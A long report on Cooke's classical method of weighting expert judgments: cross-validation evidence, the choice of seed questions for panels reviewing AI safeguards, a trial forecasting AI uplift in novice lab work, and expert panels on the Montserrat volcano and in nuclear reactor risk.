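Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested performance weights on questions that had not been used to set them. The ideal test would use the target questions, but in most studies their answers aren't known soon enough, so Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and used them to answer the removed question. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would still do better in at least 9 of 14 studies about 21% of the time, so the result was not convincing evidence of an advantage.

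Cooke objects that this test is biased against performance weights, because removing a question raises the weight of any expert who got it wrong. Colson and Cooke illustrate the bias with a coin that lands heads five times in ten tosses. One expert had put the chance of heads at 80% and the other at 20%. They did equally well, so they get equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. If the tester removes one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second under a simplified weighting rule, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail a 32% chance. If the tester removes a head instead, the missing head also gets a 32% chance, so the weighted forecast does worse than 50% on every toss. The example shows that the bias exists, but not how large it was in Clemen's 14 studies, and real experts rarely mirror each other this closely.

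Removing several questions at a time weakens this bias. In cross-validation, researchers divide the seed questions into a training set, which they use to calculate the weights, and a test set, on which they compare the weighted answers with the equally weighted ones. They repeat this for other splits and average the results. Ten seed questions, for example, can be split into eight for training and two for testing in 45 ways. Researchers have to compromise on the sizes, because weights from a small training set are unreliable and a small test set can barely show which answers are better.

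Cooke split the questions from 13 of the older panels in half, using each half to predict the other, and performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) tried every possible split (1,022 for a study with ten questions) and found that performance weights won in 45 of 62 studies. Colson and Cooke ran a corrected version of the same program on the 33 newer studies, and performance weights won in 23 when the results were averaged over training sets of every size. After removing overlaps and some older studies that Eggstaff's team had divided into parts, Colson and Cooke counted 54 wins in 73 studies across the two sets.

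Colson and Cooke prefer training sets with 80% of the questions, because the weights are then fairly stable and resemble those from the full study. With training sets of that size, performance weights beat the simple average in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen only about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies, including those 33, and performance weights did better in 42.

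Clemen was right to distrust the original comparison, but performance weights still usually beat equal weights on the test questions, by a much smaller margin. In the 33 studies, their combined score was typically 3.4 times that of equal weights on the original questions and 1.4 times on the test questions. In one study, labelled "San Diego", however, performance weights were well ahead on the original questions but behind on the test questions at every size of training set.

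### Whether the yardstick favours the method

All of these counts judge the classical model by its own score, which has two parts, calibration and information. On the test questions, performance weights improved only the information score, which in the 33 studies was about twice as high as with equal weights. Across the 49 studies, their average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Cooke and colleagues consider this a good trade, since doubling the information score roughly halves the width of the 90% ranges, and even a perfectly calibrated expert would average only about 0.5 for calibration.

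The World Health Organization found a similar trade-off when it asked experts which foods cause which diseases. According to *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, equal weights were slightly better calibrated, but performance weights were more informative and had the higher combined score in 62% of 112 panels. Many experts sat on several panels, so this is much less evidence than 112 separate studies would provide.

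Small test sets may make performance weights look better than they are, because overconfidence barely lowers the calibration score when there are few questions. With two test questions, pooled answers whose 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time would average a calibration score of about 0.56. If the ranges contained the truth only 70% of the time, with the misses split evenly above and below, the average would still be about 0.40. An overconfident pool with twice the information would therefore get a much higher combined score. This doesn't show that performance weights produce overconfident answers, but the cross-validation results can't rule it out. A range that is too narrow could hide the chance that a model's risk exceeds a company's limit.

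The distance between the pooled median and the truth is a more independent measure, since Cooke's score doesn't directly reward medians for being close to the truth. Colson and Cooke report that in the tests by Eggstaff's team, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one 74% of the time. Cooke and colleagues measured the size of the errors in the 49 studies, but on the same questions that set the weights. Errors from a plain average of the experts' medians were 1.65 times as large as those from the performance-weighted distributions and 1.46 times as large as those from the equally weighted distributions.

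Errors with equal weights were only about 13% larger than with performance weights. Most of the improvement came from averaging the experts' whole distributions instead of their medians, and this requires no seed questions. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200, and the average of their medians was 533. The median of the pooled distribution was quite close to 200 with either kind of weight.

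### Whether seed questions can tell experts apart

Gene Rowe, who reviewed the Delphi research with Wright, and Fergus Bolger argued in 2015 that unequal weights are unlikely to help much because expertise is hard to measure. According to Williams and colleagues, Bolger and Rowe thought ten seed questions were too few to establish whether an expert is calibrated, and calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration between experts would take 1,546 judgments, which is more than any panel will make.

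This is a good argument against relying on small differences in weight, but the differences between experts are often large. If a facilitator excludes anyone who has four or more of ten true answers outside their 90% ranges, she will wrongly exclude only about 1% of well-calibrated reviewers. She will exclude 83% of reviewers whose ranges contain the truth half the time, but only 12% of those whose ranges contain it 80% of the time. With 20 questions and exclusion at six or more misses, the three figures are 1%, 98% and 20%. So 10 to 20 questions will usually identify a terribly calibrated reviewer but miss a mediocre one.

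Cooke replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that Bolger and Rowe had ignored extensive public data on how experts perform. In *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015), Bolger and Rowe maintained that only experiments could settle the matter. The public data can't fully replace experiments, because almost all of it comes from seed questions, which facilitators chose partly because their answers were available.

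Large differences between experts' scores could still be due to chance, for instance if one expert was tired and another had just read the right report. Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke (2021), in *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?*, tested this on 44 studies by scrambling the panels. For each seed question, they randomly dealt the real experts' answers to the same number of imaginary experts, so an imaginary expert could have different people's answers to different questions. They did this 1,000 times for each study. If the differences between real experts were due to chance, the scrambled panels' scores should look like the real panel's. If some experts are consistently good and others consistently bad, scrambling should mix their answers and make the imaginary experts' scores more alike.

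The real panels differed from the scrambled ones far more than expected by chance. Cooke and colleagues repeated the test on 49 studies, and in 20 of them the real panel had a higher average calibration score than 95% of its scrambled versions. Chance would produce two or three such studies. They estimate that chance could still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

Equal weights can do better than badly estimated unequal ones even when experts really differ in skill. Rejecting the chance explanation therefore doesn't require rejecting equal weights, although Marti and colleagues argue that it does. Suppose two forecasters make independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weights are 60% and 40%, which give the combined forecast an error variance of 0.60. Equal weights give 0.625, but a facilitator who overestimates the difference in skill and uses 80% and 20%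 gets 0.70. Economists have found for decades that simple averages of forecasts often do as well as elaborate weighting schemes, and errors in estimating the weights are one likely reason. However, experts' calibration usually differs by much more than in this example, which leaves more to gain from weighting. Scrambling also can't show whether the experts who were consistently good on the seed questions will be good on the target questions.

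### Weights based on reputation

Some facilitators would rather not test senior experts, and could instead weight them by their colleagues' opinions or by how often they are cited. The evidence for either method is poor. In the few studies where experts ranked one another, those ranked higher tended to score lower. Citation weights did about as well as equal weights in one comparison, and Cooke found that they did worse than performance weights.

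*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2022) mentions another criticism, that such weights often exclude people who work in industry. On a safeguards panel, the weights could give almost no influence to a professional jailbreaker or a ransomware investigator who has never published a paper.

### Discussion compared with weighting

A facilitator with limited time may get more from a good discussion than from better weights. Williams and colleagues compared the two in a study of motor neurone disease. Three experts answered ten seed questions alone, then again as a group using SHELF. To make the comparison with equal weights fair, the researchers calculated the performance weights for each question from the other nine.

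| | Squared error of the median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Performance weights | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF discussion | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

Performance weights gave the most accurate medians. The other two scores are based on how much probability the whole distribution puts near the truth. On both, weighting made little difference and discussion helped more.

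With so few experts and questions, the weights also depended heavily on which questions were included. One of the three experts received no weight, but would have received the largest share, 45%, if the researchers had left out four of the ten questions. Those four asked for cases per 100,000 people instead of a percentage, and this expert's answers to them were very different from the others'. During the discussion, the expert's views on them moved closer to the group's. The expert may have received no weight because they struggled with the format, a problem that discussion could help to fix.

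In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues used data from the US intelligence forecasting tournament, where groups of about ten people followed the IDEA protocol to predict political events. Most participants who changed their forecasts after discussion became more accurate. Because data were limited, the researchers could calculate Cooke's weights for only one group in one year. The weights improved accuracy slightly, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

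Both results are hard to interpret. As in the reef study, no control group answered twice without a discussion. The researchers tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them, which should have made the weights look better than they were. But they also used a group made up of the previous year's best forecasters, who probably differed less in skill, so weighting had less room to help. That group did better than the others, though its lead was not statistically significant, and similar groups also did better in the other years that had one. This is some evidence that past accuracy helps to predict future accuracy.

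### Choosing weights for 6 to 12 reviewers

A facilitator with 6 to 12 reviewers and 10 to 20 seed questions should hold the discussion and score every reviewer, whichever weights she plans to use. Even if she uses equal weights, the scores will show whether anyone on the panel is well calibrated.

Performance weights are a reasonable choice if at least two reviewers have calibration scores above 0.05 and the seed questions closely resemble the target questions. In Colson and Cooke's cross-validation, the combined score with performance weights was typically 1.64 times the score with equal weights when at least two experts met that calibration threshold, and only 1.17 times otherwise.

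Performance weights can change a lot when a few seed questions are removed. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on which questions were used. They acknowledge that cross-validation supports the method in general, not any particular set of weights. A company would find it hard to defend releasing a model based on one reviewer's opinion if slightly different seed questions would have given all the weight to another reviewer.

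Equal weights are safer when there are fewer than about ten usable seed questions, when nobody scores above 0.05, or when the weights are this unstable. They are also safer when performance weights do worse in cross-validation, which Colson and Cooke suggest could justify switching to equal weights for that study. If several reviewers have respectable scores and one scores very poorly, the facilitator could exclude that reviewer and weight the rest equally. This fits what 10 to 20 questions can reveal, though it has been tested much less than Cooke's full method.

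"Safer" here means less dependent on luck. Equal weights won't always give the more cautious answer, and in the example with reviewers A, B and C, they made the safeguards look stronger. The facilitator should therefore write down beforehand which result will count and what would make her switch to the other, and then show the decision-maker both results.

Panels on AI safeguards could eventually provide better evidence than the database does, because some of their target questions, such as how many jailbreaks will be confirmed in 90 days, are answered within months. A company that keeps every reviewer's estimates could then check whether performance weights or a simple average would have come closer to the actual answers. After several releases, it would have its own record of how the two methods compare on the questions it cares about.

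## Finding test questions for reviewers of AI safeguards

A company's first panel has no past target questions on which to score its reviewers, so the facilitator has to find seed questions elsewhere.

### What a seed question needs

Seed questions should come from the reviewers' own field and, ideally, ask for predictions. Colson's (2016) training slides, *How to conduct a classical model study*, rank such questions highest. Questions about existing measurements in the field tie for second with predictions from a neighbouring field, and existing measurements from a neighbouring field come last. For a panel on safeguards, the field is narrower than AI. A question about next year's chip sales would test general forecasting rather than the judgment the decision needs, so a better question is how often a filter misses harmful requests.

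Reviewers must not be able to look up the answer to a test question. Colson warns against almanac questions and anything "google-able", which rules out more than it did in 2016, because a reviewer with an AI research assistant can find a figure buried in an appendix within minutes. In one of Colson's examples that avoids this problem, experts in a study of breastfeeding learned that mothers in a large American survey had stopped after 9.12 weeks on average, and then had to estimate the average for the 1,583 only children who were breastfed. A facilitator could do the same by giving reviewers GPT-5.6 Sol's published 59% refusal rate and asking for the rate on requests in languages other than English, if OpenAI had that breakdown and had not released it.

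Staff may already know an unpublished answer. If a reviewer ran the test that a question is based on, her estimate measures only her memory, and the facilitator should replace the question for everyone to keep the scores comparable.

The answer to a seed question also has to be available before the company decides. On a month-long schedule like GPT-6 Astra's, most seed questions would need answers already in company files, and a few could be predictions that resolve within two or three weeks. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate would have made a very good seed question in August 2026, but it could no longer be used once OpenAI published it.

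### Where to find seed questions about safeguards

Companies already collect much of the necessary data for other purposes. The sample questions below are invented. They all ask for percentages or fairly large counts because Cooke's scoring formula works poorly with small counts.

| Source | Sample question | When the answer is available |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished red-team results (from testers hired to attack the model) | In June, ten testers each spent 40 hours seeking ransomware help from the previous model. For what percentage of 200 listed requests did at least one tester get a useful answer? | Now |
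| Filter errors on held-out traffic (exchanges that nobody used to train the filter) | The company hid 1,000 harmful exchanges in a week of held-out traffic. What percentage did the classifier miss? | Now |
| Bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) | How many jailbreak reports will people submit to the company's reward programme in the next 21 days? | In three weeks |
| Incidents after earlier releases | How many accounts did the company ban for cyber misuse in the 60 days after it released its previous model? | Now |
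| Pending trials | In a trial that ends next month, what percentage of novices using the model will break into the test network? | In a month |

Some of these answers are less reliable than they look. Harmful exchanges are rare enough that a random sample of traffic may contain almost none, so the company has to plant known examples to measure how many the filter misses. The number of banned accounts depends on how hard the company looked for misuse. A reviewer can allow for both problems only if the question describes how the company collected the data.

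The company could also tilt the scores towards its own staff by choosing which results to turn into questions. To guard against this, the company could list every suitable result and let the facilitator draw the seed questions from the list at random. Outside reviewers need to see only the percentages, so the company can keep the jailbreaks secret.

### How well experts predicted a laboratory trial

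The best existing test of forecasts about AI's effects used a trial whose results were still pending. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience to test whether language models would help them do the kind of work involved in building a virus. It randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

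Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and no technical help from staff. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a relatively safe virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

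Before anyone knew these results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. The panel had 30 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts:

| | Success without a model | Success with a model |
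|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups. The team that designed the trial had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, which were less accurate than the typical forecaster's predictions.

Bad luck among the participants can't explain such large errors. If 16% of novices could succeed with a model, as the superforecasters expected, four or fewer out of 77 would do so only about 0.4% of the time. But the result is imprecise. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed it. Hong and colleagues calculate that with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

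Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped a little. The group with models did better on four of five tasks (the three core tasks and two others), and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This evidence is consistent with a small benefit or none, but not with a very large one.

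The differences between the groups of forecasters are also noisy. The clearest difference, between the virologists and everyone else on the success rate with a model, fell short of conventional significance (p = 0.065). When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasters, superforecasters came out lowest, biosecurity experts next and virologists highest in a little more than 75% of the samples, so the order is probably right but far from certain.

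Parry and colleagues also scored everyone on 12 questions whose answers the trial had settled, using a rule that rewards accurate and informative quantiles. The top 15 people were ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If scores depended only on individual luck, the top 15 would include no virologists about 1.5% of the time. However, the virologists may have shared one assumption that happened to be wrong. The 12 questions also overlap, since anyone who expected novices to struggle would have done well on many of them.

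The virologists greatly overestimated how well novices would do in a laboratory, with or without AI, but this may not matter much for judging safeguards. A decision about safeguards depends mainly on how much a model adds. The gap between the virologists' median forecasts with and without AI was 10 percentage points, compared with 8 for the superforecasters and 15 for the whole panel, so on this rough measure the virologists were almost as accurate as the superforecasters. A facilitator should therefore include seed questions about the difference a model or a filter makes, as well as about absolute rates. The trial supports putting some superforecasters on a panel, but it gives little reason to leave out virologists.

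### When the model changes before the decision

Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. According to METR (2026), whose researcher Luca Righetti helped lead the trial, it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, while companies typically have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and deploying it. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using quicker tests in between, as long as a company can still tighten its safeguards after release. These trials would usually finish too late to answer a target question about the newest model, but each could supply new seed questions.

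A question about an older model can still show whether a reviewer knows how uncertain to be. But she may get it right for a reason that soon stops being true. Many people explained the 2025 result by saying laboratory skill comes only from practice, and the first analysis seemed to support them. Of 60 people with models who requested materials for the DNA task, 56 asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the task.

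For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 participants used the wrong pieces of DNA, and four more used the wrong method to join them. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, and the researchers found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

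A forecaster who predicted failure in 2025 because "you can't learn lab work from a chatbot" would have scored well, but she might score badly if she reasoned the same way about the repeat that Active Site intends to run. After learning the 2025 result, Parry and colleagues' panel expected only 7% of people with models to succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial, which may be an overcorrection.

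The facilitator can reduce this problem by basing seed questions on the most recent models and including some about the change from one model to the next, such as "Sol refused 59% of these requests. What percentage will Astra refuse?" She should also record each reviewer's reasons, so that she can tell when a good score depends on an assumption that no longer holds.

### Whether skill carries over to catastrophes

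A facilitator can easily find 20 questions about filter errors, but not 20 about catastrophes. Suppose a reviewer gives a 0.1% chance to events that happen 1% of the time. Even if the facilitator asked her about 20 such events, all independent, there would be an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) that none happened, and her tenfold error would stay hidden. The facilitator would need about 300 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such event.

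A reviewer's skill may not carry over even between neighbouring tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours for computer-based biology problems. Models helped them enough to beat experts on several tests. A reviewer who had learned from such results how much AI helps novices would probably have greatly overestimated its effect in the laboratory trial.

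Parry and colleagues' survey shows that people who score well on ordinary questions may still disagree widely about the risk of a catastrophe. The researchers asked the same 77 people for the probability that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, the same as the experts' baseline for a similar event in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. Among the 15 people who had best predicted the trial, the median was 0.18% and the middle half ran from 0.01% to 0.725%. The top of that range is more than 70 times the bottom, so a company that relied only on these forecasters would still not know whether the risk was negligible.

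The trial's result changed estimates of outbreak risk only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey three months later, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it alone and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This is a sensible reaction to one imprecise trial of novices, which provides little direct evidence about what a team of trained biologists could do with AI. The median rose to 0.7% when the researchers asked the panel to imagine a more alarming later trial, in which 25% of participants succeeded with a model and 5% without one.

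A risk model that divides an attack into steps partly solves the problem. The facilitator can use seed questions to score reviewers on the steps that people can test, such as getting past a filter or completing a laboratory task, and apply performance weights only to those steps. For the other steps, such as whether anyone capable of an attack wants to carry one out, she has no evidence that the reviewers who scored well are better judges, so equal weights are easier to defend. The decision-maker can then see which parts of the final estimate depend on tested judgment.

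### Seed questions that share a cause

Suppose all 20 seed questions concern one new model, and the company has improved its classifier without telling the reviewers. A well-calibrated reviewer bases her ranges on earlier models, so nearly all the error rates turn out to be lower than her medians. Her overestimates share a single cause, but Cooke's formula treats the 20 results as independent evidence against her.

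Calleo calculates how much this lack of independence matters. The relevant correlation is between the surprises, meaning where each true answer falls within the reviewer's range of expectations. If every pair among N questions has a correlation of at least ρ, then for the usual 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles

effective number of questions ≤ N / [1 + 0.271 × (N − 1) × ρ]

The figure 0.271 reflects how sorting answers into four bins hides some of the correlation. With a minimum correlation of 0.25, ten questions are equivalent to at most 6.2 independent ones, 20 to at most 8.7, and 100 to at most 13. The facilitator can never get the equivalent of more than about 15 independent questions, however many she adds.

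Calleo also simulated perfectly calibrated experts to see how often they would get a calibration score below 0.05. This should happen to about 5% of them. The table shows the results for independent questions and for the strongest dependence that Calleo simulated:

| Seed questions | Below 0.05 if independent | Below 0.05 if strongly dependent | Effective number if strongly dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
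| 10 | 3% | 14% | 6 |
| 20 | 4% | 25% | 9 |
| 50 | 6% | 57% | 11 |
| 100 | 6% | 68% | 13 |

The rejection of 68% of good experts is therefore an extreme case, because it involves far more questions than a panel on safeguards would answer. But even with 20 questions, a facilitator who excluded everyone scoring below 0.05 could lose a quarter of her well-calibrated reviewers. Adding more questions about the same model would make this worse, because the confidence implied by the formula would grow much faster than the real evidence.

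A shared surprise lowers the scores of less-informed reviewers most, because people with better information are less exposed to it. In a simulation that mixed well-informed and poorly informed experts, the ordinary score fell below 0.05 for about 25% of the perfectly calibrated but poorly informed experts. On a safeguards panel, outsiders could therefore lose influence to company staff even if their ranges were just as honest and well judged.

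The simplest correction is to divide the statistic T by the "design effect", which is the actual number of questions divided by the effective number. Excalibur's calibration power setting already does this. If the 20 questions in the earlier example had an effective number of only ten, reviewer B's calibration score would rise from 0.0009 to 0.04 and reviewer C's from 0.43 to 0.71. C's score would still be higher, but by a factor of about 17 instead of nearly 500.

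Dependence between questions doesn't fully explain why most experts are poorly calibrated. Calleo reanalysed 45 published studies with 453 experts, 75% of whom had calibration scores below 0.05. If each study's questions had counted as only half as many independent questions, 53% would still have scored that low. Dependence also affects the experts' weights. A design effect of just 1.25 would shift more than 5% of the total weight in 29% of the studies.

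Calleo could estimate the dependence directly in three of the studies. In one, on political violence, eight of the 21 questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in different parts of the world. Each of the three sets had 18 to 21 questions but was equivalent to only about 11 to 13 independent ones. These estimates depend on assumptions about which questions are related. Data from a single panel can't fully distinguish a surprise that affected every question from a bias that affected every answer. A company with records from several releases would have a better chance of telling them apart.

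Correcting the scores doesn't necessarily improve the pooled forecast. In Calleo's simulations, the corrected weights did about as well as the ordinary ones on new questions, or slightly worse, because most of the experts whom the ordinary score penalised really were badly calibrated. The correction matters more when a facilitator uses a fixed pass mark or has to tell a reviewer why she received no weight. In cross-validation, the facilitator should also keep related questions together. If they are split between the training set and the test set, people who happened to anticipate the same surprise will do well on both.

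The facilitator can prevent much of the problem when she chooses the questions. Calleo recommends recording what each question has in common with the others. For safeguards, that would mean recording the model, the safeguard, the period and the source of the data. A facilitator who needs 15 questions might take three from each of the five sources in the table, covering several models and, if other companies will cooperate, more than one developer. Some of these questions will be less like the target questions than 15 about the newest model would be, but together they will provide more evidence about the reviewers.

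## How volcano observatories and nuclear regulators have used expert panels

The longest-running use of Cooke's method began on Montserrat, a British territory in the Caribbean, after the Soufrière Hills volcano became active in July 1995 following about 400 years of quiet. About 12,000 people lived on the 80-square-kilometre island, and the scientists who came to monitor the volcano disagreed about what it would do next. A facilitator wrote the first seed questions in a hurry.

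### The panels on Montserrat

In 1976 the authorities on Guadeloupe evacuated a large population for several months, but the expected eruption never fully developed, and scientists attacked one another in public over their disagreements. Aspinall (2006), in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, recalls that this experience led him and a colleague to suggest using Cooke's method in a future crisis. He then became the facilitator on nearby Montserrat, where scientists used a formal elicitation during a volcanic emergency for the first time.

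Aspinall included the whole monitoring team, from local technicians to visiting professors, some of whom had spent less time with the volcano. More than 70 people worked at the observatory over about ten years, and nearly all of them answered the seed questions. He wanted to test how people reasoned about hazards, not how much volcanology they knew. One question asked what percentage of deaths worldwide were caused by pyroclastic flows, which are fast avalanches of hot gas and ash, and another asked for the cost of a well-known evacuation.

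The scores gave the best-performing expert 48,000 times the weight of the worst. Aspinall reduced this ratio to 27 to 1 by lowering a setting called the calibration power. Lowering it can also correct for related seed questions, but his main reason was that the people relying on the panel found milder weights easier to accept. The pooled answers stayed about as well calibrated but became less precise. *Performance-based expert judgement* (Aspinall, 2005) describes the low setting as typical of the volcano work, so Montserrat's record is mostly evidence about a version of Cooke's method with milder weights.

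The work became more regular in December 1997, when a Risk Assessment Panel began to meet about every six months. A Scientific Advisory Committee appointed by the British government replaced it in 2003. *Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) reports that members usually estimated the probabilities of 10 to 30 events over the coming year. One was a collapse of the lava dome, a mound of thick lava over the vent. Such a collapse can produce pyroclastic flows. A computer simulation combined these probabilities with models of how far the flows would travel and data on where people lived.

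Panel members discussed the evidence before they answered. When they estimated how long the eruption would last, for instance, they knew that 167 similar eruptions around the world had lasted five years on average, and that those elsewhere in the Caribbean had lasted two to four years. If their answers differed widely, they talked again, and sometimes found that people had misunderstood the question. Because the Montserrat panel used both discussion and weighting, its results can't show how much either contributed.

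### Decisions about where people could live

On 25 June 1997 a pyroclastic flow killed 19 people inside the exclusion zone. By December the British government was considering whether to evacuate the whole island permanently. The Montserrat Volcano Observatory published estimates of what would happen over the next six months if the remaining 4,089 residents lived in different places:

| Where people live | Chance of at least one death | Chance of at least 50 deaths |
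|---|---|---|
| Where they were living at the time | 9–13% | 0.3–1.0% |
| Outside a strictly enforced exclusion zone | 0.35–0.5% | 0.2% |
| Only in the two northernmost areas | 0.18–0.22% | 0.03% |
| Only in the northernmost area | 0.12–0.15% | 0.02% |

Only 134 people were living in the most dangerous of the occupied areas. Moving them would cut the chance of any deaths by a factor of about 25, but it would reduce the chance of 50 or more deaths by much less. To reduce that chance substantially, officials would also have to move more than 600 people from the next area. In the two northernmost areas, an individual's chance of being killed by the volcano was between 1 in 120,000 and 1 in 200,000 a year, which is "minimal" on the British chief medical officer's scale.

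The volcanologist Steve Sparks, then the observatory's chief scientist, was at the meeting around 11 December where British officials saw the risk assessment. Sparks (2009), in *The management of a volcanic crisis at the Soufriere Hills Volcano, Montserrat*, says that the government then dropped the idea of abandoning the island. Sparks was describing the influence of his own work, but the assessment did show how much each further evacuation would reduce the risk, which was what officials needed to know.

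On 8 October 2002 the authorities evacuated the lower Belham Valley, on the north-western side of the volcano. The scientists put the chance of pyroclastic flows reaching the valley at 15%, and the chance of a collapse to the east at 70%. In July 2003, 210 million cubic metres of the dome collapsed towards the east, in the largest dome collapse ever recorded. The danger fell, and the residents went home after nine months away. The outcome is consistent with the 15% forecast, but it would also have been consistent with 5% or 40%, and it can't show whether a 15% risk justified displacing residents for nine months.

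The committee also assessed a plan to export volcanic sand from the ruined capital, Plymouth. It estimated that the workers would face 8 to 20 times the occupational risk of British miners and quarry workers. The government allowed controlled exports, according to *Volcanic Risk Reduction*, a statement the University of Bristol wrote to show the influence of Sparks and Aspinall's research.

The Bristol statement attributes major decisions about housing and public facilities directly to their work. Aspinall and Wadge more modestly say that most changes to the danger-zone boundaries were consistent with the committee's estimates, but that "few if any" can be traced to a specific piece of its advice. The observatory gave the authorities day-to-day guidance, and officials never formally told the committee why they had moved a boundary. The panels probably had a clear influence on a few large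 decisions and a more diffuse one on routine decisions. Montserrat never set a tolerable level of volcanic risk, so officials had no fixed number to compare the estimates with.

### How the forecasts compared with events

Aspinall (2013), in *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation*, compared 110 of the panels' forecasts with what happened. He used the Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the forecast's Brier score divided by the Brier score of a baseline forecast. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that is no better than the baseline scores zero or less. Of the 110 forecasts, 84 scored above zero, including 61 of the 75 that concerned threats to life. (That is 81%, although Aspinall gives it as 83%.)

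This is a better record than most expert panels have, because these experts forecast the events that mattered instead of answering seed questions. But the baseline may have been easy to beat. Aspinall and Wadge describe it as "uninformed", and if it was 50%, a forecaster could beat it by giving a 40% chance to an event that then didn't happen. The count also doesn't show by how much the forecasts beat the baseline. Many of the forecasts concerned the same few processes in the same volcano, so they amount to fewer than 110 independent tests.

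Aspinall also didn't compare the weighted forecasts with a simple average of the same people's answers. The experts' judgments were evidently useful, but the comparison he did make can't show that the weights improved them.

Some forecasts were also very uncertain. The panel gave a median probability of 34%, with a range from 6% to 66%, that the next significant development within a year would be lava starting to flow again. Given this forecast, an official could reasonably prepare for either outcome, and that may have been the right response.

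Aspinall and Wadge add that no event surprised the scientists or exceeded the sizes they had considered, and that the volcano killed nobody between June 1997 and the time they wrote. Several flows travelled far enough towards populated areas that they could have killed people if the authorities hadn't restricted access. The safety record also depended on the observatory's instruments and the officials who enforced the zones. The committee has continued its work since the lava stopped in 2010. At its 27th meeting it predicted no increase in activity over the following year, according to Discover MNI's *Increased Volcanic Activity Unlikely in the Coming Year, Says Scientific Advisory Committee* (2022).

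### Estimating the chance of a reactor meltdown

Nuclear regulators needed probabilities for accidents that had hardly ever happened. For the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, usually called WASH-1400, a team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen broke possible accidents down into chains of equipment failures and human errors. The team used operating records to estimate how often each part failed. When the records were too thin, it asked experts for estimates, and it documented their answers so readers could see how widely the experts differed. Overall, the team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

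In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the general approach in WASH-1400 but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced that it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misread the situation. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk, so its account of how accidents would happen held up better than its estimate of overall risk.

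Even the total is still hard to check after decades of reactor operation around the world. By 2011 the world's power reactors had operated for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, with three major accidents involving melted cores, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At the estimated rate of one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more by then was about 4%, which suggests the estimate was too low. But Rasmussen's team studied American reactors, and Chernobyl's was a very different Soviet design. Without Chernobyl, the evidence against the estimate is weak, since the chance of two or more accidents was about 16%.

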